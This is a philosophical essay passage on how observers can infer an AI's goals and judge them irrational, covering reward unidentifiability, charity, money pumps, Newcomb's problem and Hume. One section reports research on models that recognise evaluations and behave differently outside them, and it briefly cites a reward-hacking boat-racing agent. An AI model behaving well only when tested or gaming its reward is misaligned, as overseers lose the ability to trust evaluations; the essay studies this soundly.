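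Suppose, for illustration, that the shortest program for the AI's policy is 10,000 characters long. Adding an instruction to apply the planner to the reward function turns any pair that fits this policy into a program for it. If that instruction takes 50 characters, no fitting pair can be shorter than 9,950 characters. The degenerate pairs add little to the policy itself. One adds only an instruction to value whatever the policy prescribes and then do what one values most, which might take 100 characters. That pair is therefore at most 150 characters longer than the shortest pair that fits, whatever the AI really wants.

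Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible pair is longer. This doesn't follow from the previous point, and their arguments for it are informal. A sensible account of a person has to include where she goes wrong and by how much. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. To capture this bias, an account would need to include its exact size and the reason it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. An account that only reproduces what people do needs none of this. Armstrong and Mindermann add that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule that separates goals from errors.

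This is the weakest step in their argument. The sensible pair could be very complicated and still be the shortest way to produce the behaviour. If the factory's AI works by searching for schedules that score well on output, the shortest program for its policy may consist of that search and that score. The degenerate pairs would then have to contain both, plus something more. The argument may also prove too much. Someone could replace the laws of physics with the "law" that everything happens exactly as it did, and physicists don't usually think this makes Occam's razor useless.

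Another of their results doesn't need the conjecture. If a planner and reward function fit an AI's behaviour, reversing both gives another pair that fits equally well. An AI that wants as many units as possible and plans well behaves identically to one that wants as few as possible and plans, with equal skill, for the opposite of what it wants. The second description is longer by little more than two minus signs. One common way of turning lengths into probabilities halves the probability for each extra bit, so if the reversal adds three bits, the original description is only 8 times as probable as the reversed one.

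Even that margin depends on the programming language. Switching from one language to another changes the length of any description by at most a fixed amount, but that amount depends on the two languages and can be arbitrarily large. Someone could design a language that writes the sensible pair as "0" and needs pages for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict their results to "reasonable" languages, in which the operations that build the degenerate pairs are short, but they admit that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable.

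The philosopher David Lewis (1983) faced the same problem with laws of nature in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*. He held that the laws are the regularities in whichever system of truths best combines simplicity with informativeness. But any system can be reduced to one short axiom by inventing a word that applies only to things in worlds where the whole system is true. Lewis therefore allowed only basic words that stand for natural properties. One could likewise require that an AI's goals be written in words such as "output" and "silence", and rule out "whatever the timetable prescribes". This would deal with the greedy pair in the table, but the observer would have to decide which goals are natural before measuring simplicity.

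Other repairs don't work much better. Counting a program's running time as well as its length still favours the indifferent planner, which takes barely longer to run than the policy. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex excludes all three rows of the table, but it still allows an explanation that uses one row on some nights and another on the rest.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about the goal or the planner that she could not get from observation alone. Humans constantly judge each other's goals and mistakes, and they often agree. If the result is right, they can do this only because they share such assumptions.

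### The principle of charity

Philosophers were looking for these assumptions long before anyone built a reward-learning machine. Donald Davidson asked how an interpreter could understand a speaker of an unknown language if she can see only which sentences he accepts as true and when. If he accepts a sentence in wet weather, it may mean that it is raining, or it may mean that the weather is dry and he is wrong every time. Here too, one observation depends on two unknowns, the meaning and the belief. Davidson's answer was the principle of charity, the rule that an interpreter should ascribe beliefs and desires that make the agent largely reasonable. *A New Approach to Charity* traces the idea back to the philosopher W. V. Quine. Davidson himself admitted that the name is misleading, because he didn't think charity was optional for the interpreter.

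Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, used an imaginary man called Karl. The interpreter knows every physical fact about Karl and has to work out what he believes and wants. Two of Lewis's constraints match the two unknowns in Armstrong and Mindermann's model. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does, which limits the planner. His beliefs and desires should also be the ones we would have in his place, given a shared way of learning from experience and a shared set of basic values. This limits the reward function, and it bars the interpreter from ascribing bizarre basic desires. If Karl sits in an empty hall at two in the morning, she shouldn't credit him with a basic desire for silent halls when a wish to be alone would do. (Elizabeth Anscombe went further and thought some wants unintelligible unless the person can say what is desirable about them.)

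Together these constraints rule out the pairs in the table. The indifferent and anti-greedy pairs fail because the AI's actions don't serve its desires. The greedy pair makes the AI perfectly effective, but fails because it gives the AI a basic desire to do whatever a timetable prescribes. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* argues that naturalness matters to Lewis's account of meaning only because it matters to his account of rationality. If so, preferring goals with natural descriptions is also a judgement about what it is reasonable to want.

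Daniel Dennett's version puts more weight on prediction. He describes taking the "intentional stance" towards something, which means treating it as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expecting it to act accordingly. The engineer does this when she expects the AI to order extra steel before a public holiday. On this view, she is justified in saying the AI has a goal if doing so helps her predict its behaviour well.

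Every pair in the table fits the whole policy equally well, but the engineer has only a log of past nights. She can use "it wants output" to predict what the AI will do during a strike, whereas "it wants to do whatever its policy prescribes" gives her no prediction until she knows the policy. That is a good reason to use the ordinary description, though two ordinary descriptions, such as a wish for silence and a stubborn error about bearings, may make the same predictions.

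### Charity towards a stronger reasoner

Charity relies on the observer's own idea of what is reasonable. Humans can usually apply it to each other because they are alike, but even they disagree about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people gave different answers about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. If the agent reasons better than the observer, the observer's idea of what is reasonable is also in doubt.

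Later, in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), Lewis wrote that he had stated his problem too individualistically, and that an interpreter should consider Karl as a member of a kind. This makes sense for a human, because the interpreter can compare his odd behaviour with what other humans do. It helps less with an AI more intelligent than any human. The AI's kind might consist of copies of itself, which would share its faults, and a human who counted it as one of her own kind would be assuming the point at issue.

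The constraints on the planner and the reward function can also conflict. The engineer can interpret the AI as planning excellently for a bizarre goal, silence, or as pursuing a sensible goal, output, but planning poorly because it misjudged the bearings. Under the principle of charity, she should avoid attributing either fault, but the principle doesn't specify which to accept when she can't avoid both. Lewis allowed that where no interpretation is best, there may be no definite fact about what Karl wants.

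If interpreters strictly followed the rule against ascribing bizarre desires, they could never discover that an agent had a senseless final goal. They would have to describe a paperclip maximizer as something like a manufacturer that greatly overestimates demand, though that description would not change how many paperclips it made. They could then say that no superintelligence has a senseless goal, but this would be true of the machines they interpreted only because of their rule for ascribing goals.

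A defender of charity needn't apply it so strictly. *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) describes Lewis's picture of everyday psychology as built around a *defeasible* presumption of rationality, one that contrary evidence can overturn. Suppose the maximizer gets round a thousand different obstacles, and every time the result is more paperclips. A thousand unrelated errors would be unlikely to have the same result, so the interpreter should give up the idea that it wants ordinary profit. Colin McGinn also attacks the strict version in *Radical interpretation and epistemology* (1986). He argues that if interpretation had to be charitable, sceptical worries about the external world or other minds would never arise, which he thinks absurd.

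The engineer might therefore drop the assumption that the AI shares her values and keep only the assumption that it plans well. This seems the safer of charity's two assumptions when the agent reasons better than she does, but it can still be wrong. An observer who assumed that KataGo always plans well would have to conclude that it wanted to lose its ring of stones. Economists run a similar risk when they infer people's preferences from their choices. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that failing to reach an achievable goal doesn't show that someone wanted to fail.

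### Evidence from training and from inside

So far the observer has seen only behaviour. Lewis gave his interpreter far more information, including facts about Karl's inner parts, his physical history and the causal relations within him. The builders of an AI have some of this information too, since they can keep records of its training and inspect its code or neural network.

Training records can help show whether an odd act serves a strange goal or is a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a program that played a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. It kept crashing round in circles instead of finishing the course, because it had found a bug that earned it a high score this way, and its training rewarded the score. Someone who assumed that it was trying to win the race would have thought it hopeless. Similarly, if the engineer knows that her company rewarded the factory's AI for units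 per week in training, she has evidence that it wants output and that the pause is either a clever precaution or an error.

An agent's training doesn't prove what its goals are, because the agent needn't end up wanting what training rewarded. Armstrong and Mindermann make a parallel point about humans. Some researchers hope to explain human biases as good solutions to the problems of an ancestral environment. This would require human goals to roughly match what evolution selected for, and they certainly don't.

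To illustrate evidence from inside an agent, Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game. Alice holds a full house, three kings and two tens. Only four tens would beat her, which is an unlikely hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet instead of folding. She may want to win the money and think, given the cards, that she probably will. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and think, given his confidence, that he has the better hand. Calling is sensible in both cases, given what she believes about the hands, even though the two goals are opposites.

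Now suppose that Alice is a computer program and we can read her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both versions call in this hand, but we can tell from the code which one is trying to win the money.

This only works if the variable labelled as her chance of winning stands for that, and a programmer could have mislabelled it. A neural network has no such labels, so someone has to work out what its internal quantities represent. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this with the old problem of how symbols get their meaning. The observer therefore still has to assume, for example, that a quantity which tracks the cards and feeds into the choice is an estimate. But this assumption is about how agents work, and it leaves open what is worth wanting. In the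 factory, if a quantity inside the AI tracked noise in the hall and determined the schedule, that would be evidence that the AI wanted silence, even if the engineer could see no reason for anyone to want it.

### Agents that are still learning, and agents that recognise a test

Another approach is to make an explicit assumption about the planner and see how much can be inferred with it. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that act badly at first and then improve. Most earlier methods assume that the agent already acts more or less optimally, so they would wrongly count its early mistakes as evidence of its preferences.

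One of their assumptions is that the agent is a no-regret learner, whose average loss per step, compared with acting as well as possible throughout, shrinks towards zero. In the simplest case, where the agent faces the same choice again and again, an observer can then do nearly as well as the agent by guessing that it most prefers whatever it did last, but she can't learn much more than that. If the AI stops the line on every night of a long trial, it has acted as well as possible whether it cares only about stopping or values stopping and running equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that every method of inferring the full reward function has a case in which its total error grows in proportion to the length of the trial.

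An observer can learn more about an agent's rewards if the agent sometimes takes its second choice. Boltzmann learners do this. They choose each action with a probability proportional to exp(βR), where R is the agent's current estimate of the action's reward and β is how strongly rewards guide its choices. If such an AI stops on 80% of nights and runs on 20%, the estimated gap between the two rewards is ln(80/20)/β, or about 1.39 when β is 1. As the AI learns, the observer's average error shrinks towards zero, provided that the AI's own estimates improve fast enough and it tries every option. Similar guarantees for some other measures of error are still conjectures.

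The result depends on the model's assumption that β is zero or above. If β were −1, the same record would give a gap of −1.39, and the AI would be stopping the line on most nights because it disliked stopping. The assumption excludes this case, which is the anti-planner again. It is a plausible assumption for an agent that learns at all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the Boltzmann model doesn't capture the limits of real human reasoning.

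An agent that can recognise tests poses a different problem, because the observer may never see the part of its policy that matters. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, considers two hypotheses about an agent that predict identical behaviour in every situation a test covers and different behaviour elsewhere. He proves that no result of the test can tell them apart. The proof follows almost directly from the assumption that such a pair exists, and he presents the result as conditional. Such pairs are more plausible when an agent can recognise tests, and more testing of the same recognisable kind won't separate them. To show that such an agent can be built, he fine-tuned a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, which then complied perfectly when explicit signals marked an evaluation and behaved differently in equivalent contexts without them.

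This can happen without scheming. The agent may have learned to rely on some feature that tests have and ordinary use lacks, which looks the same as scheming within the test. Santos-Grueiro suggests that evidence from inside the system might distinguish the two, but considers it an open problem to show that an internal feature reflects a lasting commitment rather than a habit tied to the test.

He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between testing and ordinary use. The limit depends on how much information the agent has about whether it is being tested, and is zero if it has none. The engineer should therefore make her trials look to the AI like any other night. It could easily recognise a test if she played recorded machine noise at two in the morning in a hall that had never had any before.

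## Defining irrationality by inconsistency

Suppose the builders overcome these difficulties and learn the factory AI's preferences by looking inside it, and the engineer trusts their findings. She still has to decide whether those preferences are irrational. The AI may know better than she does what is worth wanting, so she would like a test that doesn't rely on her own opinion of silence. The most promising test is whether the AI's preferences are consistent. If they conflict with each other, the AI goes wrong by its own standards, regardless of hers.

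Hume's view of reason suggests inconsistency as the test of irrationality. He wrote that someone could prefer the end of the whole world to a scratch on his finger without going against reason. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) calls the modern version moderate Humeanism, the view that no preference is irrational by itself but several can be irrational together. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) describes the standard theory of rational decision as an exact statement of this view. The theory's axioms set out what consistency requires, and decision theorists usually apply them to every agent in every situation.

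### Four axioms

The best-known axioms come from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who published their theory in the 1940s. The axioms concern preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability, and a certain outcome counts as a gamble with a probability of 1. Demski, who works on the theory of AI agents, lists four:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
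- Transitivity: if the agent likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
- Continuity: if Y lies between X and Z in the agent's ranking, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
- Independence: if the agent prefers X to Y, it also prefers a 50% chance of X to a 50% chance of Y when the other half of the gamble is the same. The same goes for any other chance above zero.

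Call a pause at night A, a pause at noon B and no pause C, and suppose that an AI ranks them in that order and satisfies the axioms. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that one can then give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the AI always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. To find the expected utility of a gamble X, one multiplies the utility u of each outcome o by its probability and adds up the results:

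EU(X) = Σ P(o) u(o).

The scale is arbitrary, so let A have a utility of 1 and C a utility of 0. If the AI is indifferent between B and a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, the utility of B is 0.7. The AI must then prefer a certain pause at noon (B), worth 0.7, to a coin toss between a pause at night (A) and no pause (C), worth 0.5. If it prefers the coin toss, its preferences conflict. The engineer could establish this without a view on when a factory should pause, because the calculation doesn't depend on what A, B and C are.

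### Paying to end up where you started

Circular preferences violate transitivity. Suppose an AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and that it currently has A. A trader offers it C in exchange for A and 1 credit, and it accepts because it prefers C. It then accepts B for C and 1 credit, and A for B and 1 credit, for the same reason. Now it has A again and is 3 credits poorer, and the trader can start over. Decision theorists call this a money pump, and many of them conclude that circular preferences are irrational. They assume that an agent which prefers one thing to another will pay at least some small amount to get it.

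Reasons that seem sensible can produce such a circle. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a job candidate in 1955 who could become a full professor on $5,000, an associate professor on $5,500 or an assistant professor on $6,000. The candidate prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small and the higher pay when it is large. So he prefers the full professorship to the associate one, the associate to the assistant, and the assistant to the full. A corrupt dean charges him $20 for each change of contract. After three changes he is back to his original offer and has lost $60.

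An agent that foresaw the trader's offers could avoid being exploited. Suppose the AI knows that the trader plans three offers and will leave as soon as the AI declines one. The AI can work out that it would accept the third offer, so accepting the second would leave it with A and 3 credits poorer. It would rather have C and be only 1 credit poorer, so it accepts the first offer and declines the second. It has not been exploited, because it paid 1 credit for something it wanted and kept it.

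Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The trader first asks the AI for 1 credit to go away, which would leave it with A. If it refuses, he will offer a free swap of A for B, and if it refuses again, a free swap of A for C. An AI that thinks ahead starts from the last offer, where it would take C. At the second offer it would therefore be choosing between B and C, and it would take B. So the first offer is a choice between B and A minus 1 credit. If the AI prefers A to B by more than 1 credit, it pays, although it could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, also argue that foresight doesn't protect agents with circular preferences.

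This AI plans without error and still pays, so greater intelligence wouldn't help it unless it led the AI to change its preferences. Gustafsson doesn't think it matters that hardly any agent will ever meet such a trader, because whether an agent is rational shouldn't depend on its luck.

### What the money pumps assume

Many writers on AI safety cite "coherence theorems", which supposedly show that an agent is open to avoidable losses unless it acts as expected utility theory prescribes. Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that no such theorems exist. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved what follows if an agent satisfies their axioms, but not that an agent which breaks one will lose anything. That conclusion follows from money-pump arguments only with further assumptions, which may be false. Thornley also notes that people outside AI safety usually conclude that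 agents *ought* to satisfy an axiom, whereas those within it conclude that sufficiently advanced agents *will*.

Part of this dispute is about the word "theorem". Given enough stated assumptions, one can prove that an agent that never pays for what it could keep for free has preferences of a certain form, and some people would call that a coherence theorem. But the assumptions matter, especially for proving completeness.

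According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many philosophers don't think that rationality requires completeness, which means having an opinion about every pair of options. Most decision theorists follow Richard Jeffrey in allowing an agent to have gaps in its preferences, as long as it could fill them without breaking the other rules.

A gap in preferences is different from indifference. If the AI were indifferent between a pause at night and two hours at half speed, a charge of 1 credit for the pause would make it choose half speed. If it can't compare the two, it may still be unable to compare them when the pause costs 1 credit. A trader might exploit this. The AI swaps a pause for half speed, since neither is better, and then pays 1 credit to swap back for the same reason. It has now paid for something it already had. Gustafsson admits that this pump doesn't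 force the AI to pay. The AI could just as reasonably stop after the first swap, and then the trader has only exchanged one arrangement for another.

The AI could also protect itself by remembering what it had given up. It once had a free pause, so it could adopt a rule against buying the same pause for a credit. Gustafsson's arguments rule this out by assuming that an agent's next choice should depend only on the options still open to it, a principle he calls decision-tree separability. Thornley thinks one assumption that money pumps require is probably false. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) likewise argues that an agent can be instrumentally rational without satisfying expected utility theory.

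But an AI that remembers its choices is also constrained by them. Once it has given up the free pause for half speed, it must act as if half speed were better than a pause that costs a credit. The more choices it makes, the more it behaves like an agent with no gaps in its preferences.

An AI with circular preferences could try the same rule and refuse all three of the trader's offers, but it would then have to turn down C at the end and keep A, although it prefers C to A. An AI with a gap in its preferences can follow the rule without ever acting against a preference. The case against circular preferences is therefore stronger than the case against incomplete ones, at least for an agent that can remember its choices.

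### When two outcomes are the same

Even circular preferences can stop being circular if the agent may describe its options differently. Filipović and Mamou both discuss Broome's example of Maurice, who would rather stay at home than visit Rome because cities bore him. He would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home, because he thinks it cowardly to turn down the mountains and stay at home.

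His preferences are circular, yet he hardly seems irrational. His obvious defence is that he is comparing four outcomes, not three, because staying at home as a coward is different from staying at home with nothing to be ashamed of. His ranking of the four is not circular: home without cowardice comes first, then Rome, then the mountains, then home with cowardice.

But anyone can use this defence. Filipović imagines an investor called Herb who cares only about his returns. Herb prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because of odd feelings about each pairing. He could say that "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen" are different outcomes, so his preferences aren't circular either. The factory's AI could say the same about a pause at night. If every such difference counts, no agent has circular preferences, and the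 trader has just sold the AI three things it wanted. Anyone who measures how consistent a language model's choices are has to decide first which differences count.

Broome concluded that some rule has to limit how finely an agent may divide outcomes. He proposed treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice is such a difference, because it makes staying at home worse, but the presence of Volkswagen on a list presumably isn't. One could instead let Herb divide outcomes as he pleases but require him to be indifferent between his two Fiats. Either rule requires someone to judge a particular preference irrational even though it is consistent with all the agent's others, and a Humean can't accept that. Broome thought that a Humean must therefore either allow any pattern of choices or stop being a Humean.

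The money pumps need a similar rule. Suppose the AI doesn't mind paying 1 credit for A, but hates doing so when it could have kept A for free. It would then refuse the trader's first offer and could keep its original preferences. Gustafsson replies that caring about this difference is irrational. That may well be right, but it is a judgement about what to care about, and the engineer chose consistency as her test to avoid making such judgements.

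Mamou defends the Humean. He thinks decision theory applies only once someone has described the options in every detail that matters to the agent. If Maurice cares about cowardice, it belongs in the description from the start, and he can't add details later to get out of a contradiction. This could work in the factory, because the builders can supposedly see how the AI represents its options. If it represents a pause at night identically in both comparisons, and still ranks it above a pause at noon and below no pause, its preferences really are circular.

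Filipović doubts that many agents would fail such a test. An agent that ranks one thing high in one comparison and low in another is usually responding to some difference, which can be included in the description. Herb's feelings about Volkswagen, for example, are relevant to him. The philosopher James Dreier proposed checking Maurice's answers to hypothetical questions, such as whether he would prefer home to the mountains if there were nothing cowardly about it. Filipović replies that Herb could have a suitable answer to every such question and his preferences would look just as circular.

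Filipović suggests that we stop dividing outcomes more finely and accept that transitivity is required in some domains and not in others. It might be required of an investor who only wants returns, but not of a man who worries about being a coward. The engineer could then call Herb irrational without saying the same of Maurice. But she would no longer have one test for every agent and choice, and someone would have to decide which domain the factory belongs to.

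Humans can usually manage without settling this, since most of them agree about cases like cowardice and Volkswagens. The engineer can't count on the AI to agree with her. It may treat two nights as different because of a pattern in the vibration readings that she can't detect, or because of a difference that gives nobody a reason to prefer either night. The same question arises about days of the week with the man who doesn't mind pain on a Tuesday. To tell whether the AI's preferences conflict, the engineer would have to know which differences are worth caring about, but she wanted a test that would work even if the AI knew this better than she did.

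### Behaviour always maximises something

If the engineer can observe only the AI's behaviour, she can't show that it is inconsistent, because, as the AI researcher Rohin Shah has pointed out, any behaviour maximises some utility function. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that a utility function can rate everything an agent has actually done above any other history, for example by giving the actual history a utility of 1 and every other history a utility of 0. Under such a function, an AI that paid 3 credits to get back to where it started has maximised its utility. Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy planner similarly treats the AI as wanting to do whatever it does.

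Shah was discussing whether advanced AI will be goal-directed, which roughly means consistently doing whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. All behaviour maximises some utility function, including behaviour that isn't goal-directed, so maximising one doesn't show that an AI has goals in this sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but says it misses an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour.

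Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, also disagrees with Shah. Such a force would not guarantee goal-directed behavior, but it might arise because an AI that notices it has paid 3 credits for nothing has a reason, by its own standards, to change the preferences that led it to pay.

But the agent has that reason only if it counts the missing credits as a loss. If it valued the whole history, payments included, it would find nothing to correct. This answer to Shah therefore requires limiting what utility may depend on, for instance by allowing credits and pauses but not entire histories. That is a more general version of Broome's problem, but it may be easier to solve, since few people expect anyone to build an AI that cares about one exact sequence of events.

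### Newcomb's problem

Two agents can agree about the outcomes, have the same consistent preferences among them, and still disagree about what to do. The usual example is Newcomb's problem. A clear box holds 1,000 credits, and a closed box holds either 1,000,000 credits or nothing. An AI may take only the closed box or both boxes. A predictor that is right 99% of the time has already forecast its choice. The predictor put 1,000,000 credits in the closed box if it expected the AI to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise.

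*Evidential* decision theorists treat each act as evidence about what is in the closed box, and compare acts by the expected amount given that evidence. If the AI takes only the closed box, the predictor has probably foreseen this, so the expected amount is 99% of 1,000,000, or 990,000 credits. If the AI takes both boxes, it has a 99% chance of 1,000 credits and a 1% chance of 1,001,000, so the expected amount is 11,000. Evidential decision theorists therefore take one box, and would do so with any predictor that is right more than 50.05% of the time.

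*Causal* decision theorists think the AI should take both boxes, because the predictor has already filled the closed box or left it empty, and nothing the AI does now can change that. If p is the probability that the closed box is full, taking only that box yields 1,000,000p credits on average, and taking both yields 1,000,000p + 1,000, which is 1,000 more whatever p is.

Each side has an argument that the other finds hard to dismiss. Evidential theorists point out that about 99 in 100 agents who take one box leave with a million credits, while about 99 in 100 who take both leave with only a thousand. Causal theorists answer that the predictor favoured the first group before anyone chose, and that each of them gave up 1,000 credits for no reason. They add that producing a sign of a good outcome doesn't always help bring it about. Suppose that a gene causes both heart disease and a taste for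 tea, and that tea itself is harmless. Giving up tea won't make anyone's heart healthier, even though it may be a sign of a healthy heart. Evidential theorists can reply that someone who already knows how much she likes tea learns nothing more about her genes by drinking it.

The axioms can't settle this, because they constrain how an agent ranks gambles without specifying which gamble an act amounts to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, anyone who applies expected utility theory has to explain what it means to assign a probability on the supposition that the agent chooses an act. Evidential and causal theorists explain this differently, and an agent who follows either explanation can obey all four axioms.

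This could matter for programs, which might face choices like Newcomb's more often than people do, because someone can run a copy of a program to find out what it will do. If the engineer were a causal theorist and saw the AI leave 1,000 credits behind, she would think it had made a mistake. She might be right, but she couldn't show it by finding a conflict in the AI's preferences.

### When thinking takes time

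Filipović notes that decision theorists usually describe an ideally rational agent and leave aside the cognitive limits of actual agents. Suppose an AI wants as many bolts as possible and can have either a crate of 390 or a crate holding 17 × 23. If it takes the 390, its choice conflicts with its preference, because 17 × 23 is 391. The AI has gone wrong if it had plenty of time to multiply, but that is much less clear if it had to answer before it could finish. Every agent, however powerful, will face some calculations it can't finish in time, so none fully meets the ideal.

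Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, work with a standard that takes such limits into account. An agent has bounded optimality if its program does at least as well as any other program that could run on the same machine in the same environment. In symbols, the best program is

l* = argmax V(l, M, E), for l in L(M),

where M is the machine, L(M) is the set of programs it can run, E is the environment, and V is the value of the behaviour that results. Russell and Subramanian doubt that anyone will dispute that such systems are desirable. They also argue that people can build programs and prove that they meet the standard, and they define a weaker version that may be easier to work with. Psychologists such as Falk Lieder and Tom Griffiths apply a similar idea to humans under the name resource rationality. The question there is whether a way of thinking makes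 good use of a person's limited time and mental effort.

By this standard, the same choice can be a fault in one agent and not in another. Suppose a delivery reaches the factory late. The AI can keep its old schedule, or it can stop the line while it computes a new one that would yield 20 more units. A stopped line loses 40 units an hour. A slow machine would need three hours, so it would lose 120 units to gain 20. A machine 60 times faster would need three minutes and lose only 2 units. Keeping the old schedule is therefore a fault only in a machine that could compute the new one in less than half an hour.

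Suppose both machines keep to the old schedule. They have the same goal, beliefs and decision rule. The slow machine has done the best it could, but the fast one has needlessly lost 18 units. A stronger reasoner has fewer excuses because it could have worked out more, even though it often deserves more benefit of the doubt when it does something odd, as the engineer's colleague argued.

In practice, neither machine would know exactly how much it would gain by thinking, and estimating this also takes time. An agent that tried to justify every minute of thought beforehand would never start. Bounded optimality avoids this regress because it applies to whole programs. The slow machine may follow a simple rule, such as never stopping the line to compute, and lose 50 units on some unusual night as a result. If no other program would do better on that machine over all the nights it faces, the loss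 doesn't show a fault in the machine.

How a program rates also depends on the environment it is judged in. KataGo, the Go program that kept losing large rings of stones, had played for years without anyone exploiting this weakness. A version that spent part of its time checking for rings would have done far better against the adversary, but it might have played no better, and perhaps slightly worse, against ordinary opponents. So the weakness might be a serious fault in a program that has to withstand attack but no fault in one meant for ordinary games.

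The engineer can use consistency as one formal standard for herself, her colleague and a superintelligence. But first she has to decide which outcomes count as the same, which decision rule the agent should follow and how much thinking it could have done. Suppose she treats all pauses at night as the same outcome, counts lost credits as a loss and judges an AI that has hours to think. If it keeps paying the trader to bring it back to where it started, she can call its preferences irrational, however intelligent it is. But if it wants an hour of silence for its own sake, plans for it well and never trades in circles, she will find no inconsistency.

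## Whether a final goal can be irrational in itself

The engineer may still think it senseless to want silence in an empty hall, even if the AI wants it consistently and knows every relevant fact. To defend this opinion, she needs a standard that applies to final goals themselves. Hume denied that there could be one, and philosophers have since debated his claim using imagined people with very odd preferences.

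### Hume's denial

Hume gives three examples of preferences that he thinks are not contrary to reason in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. The first is preferring the end of the world to a scratched finger. The others are choosing one's own ruin to spare a stranger the slightest unease, and preferring what one admits is a lesser good to a greater one. So his claim isn't limited to selfish preferences.

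Hume accepts that a passion, his word for a desire or emotion, can be called unreasonable in two senses. It may depend on a belief in something that doesn't exist, or the person may choose means that won't achieve the end. Someone who wants a fruit because he thinks it's delicious will stop wanting it when he learns that it isn't.

Hume gives two arguments that a passion itself can't be contrary to reason. The first is that reason alone never moves anyone to act. We use reason to discover which causes have which effects, but the discovery doesn't move us if we care about neither. Hume infers that reason can't hold anyone back either, because only another impulse can resist an impulse. The second argument is that passions, even anger, don't represent anything and so can't be false.

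The argument about representation goes too far as it stands, because the AI's wish for silence is about something, namely the hall between two and three in the morning. Later Humeans usually grant this and say that a desire, unlike a belief, isn't supposed to match the way things are. If the hall is noisy, the AI makes no mistake by wanting it quiet. The argument about motives may be sound, but it proves less than Hume wanted. A critic could agree that reason alone moves nobody and still hold that people sometimes want things they have good reason not to want.

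If Hume is right, no final goal is irrational, however intelligent the agent. A superintelligence that had no false beliefs and chose its means well wouldn't be unreasonable even in the two loose senses he allows. But that wouldn't make its goals reasonable, because Hume says the understanding can then neither justify a passion nor condemn it. So the engineer can't call the AI's wish for silence irrational, and her colleague can't cite the AI's intelligence to call it rational. The same would be true of the engineer's wish for more units if she wanted them for their own sake.

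Hume also explains why the engineer might feel that reason is on her side. Some desires are calm, such as kindness to children, the love of life and a general wish for what is good. They cause so little commotion that people mistake them for conclusions of reason. The engineer may simply have a calm preference for useful things. But she could feel the same calm about something she was right about, so the explanation doesn't show that she is wrong.

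### Tuesdays, radios, mud and grass

The best-known example used against Hume is Derek Parfit's man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In the passage Bostrom quotes, the man would always rather face great suffering on a coming Tuesday than the mildest pain on another day. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. His indifference isn't based on any theory about Tuesdays, and Parfit calls it "a bare fact".

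Parfit uses the case to show that a preference can be irrational even if it rests on no false belief. The man already treats pain as worth avoiding, and pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday, so he is making an exception where there is no relevant difference. Some people compare this with science, where nobody should accept a law of nature that exempts Tuesdays without evidence for the exemption. They conclude that arbitrary exceptions are a fault in goals too.

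Even if they are right, this standard wouldn't condemn every goal that people find senseless. A paperclip maximizer's goal is very simple and makes no exceptions, while some human preferences include distinctions that are hard to justify. Someone waking up in hospital would probably rather learn that she had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday than that she faces one hour of it today. Many philosophers think this preference is rational, even though it favours more pain. If so, the timing of a pain can matter, and anyone who agrees with Parfit that the Tuesday man is irrational has to explain why the day of the week can't matter too.

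In a thought experiment by Warren Quinn, Radio Man turns on every radio within his reach, but not in order to hear anything. *Reasons for Actions and Desires*, by the philosopher Ulrike Heuer, uses this example to argue against the Humean view that all reasons for action come from desires. *Heuer's Argument Against the Humean Theory* (2014), a blog post, sets out her reasoning. Heuer takes Humeans to believe that anything can be the object of a desire, and that an action has at least slight justification if it will satisfy one. Most of them also think that desiring something is just being disposed to do what will bring it about. Radio Man has such a disposition, so on this view he must desire that the radios be on and have some reason to turn them on, yet he seems to have none.

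The blog post answers that a Humean can require more of a desire than a disposition to act. It proposes that someone desires an outcome only if he is disposed to bring it about *because* the thought of it pleases him and the thought of its absence displeases him. Radio Man therefore has a small reason to turn on the radios if he enjoys the thought of them all being on, but otherwise he has an urge rather than a desire. This definition still allows a desire for anything, because it restricts what kind of state a desire is, not what the state is about.

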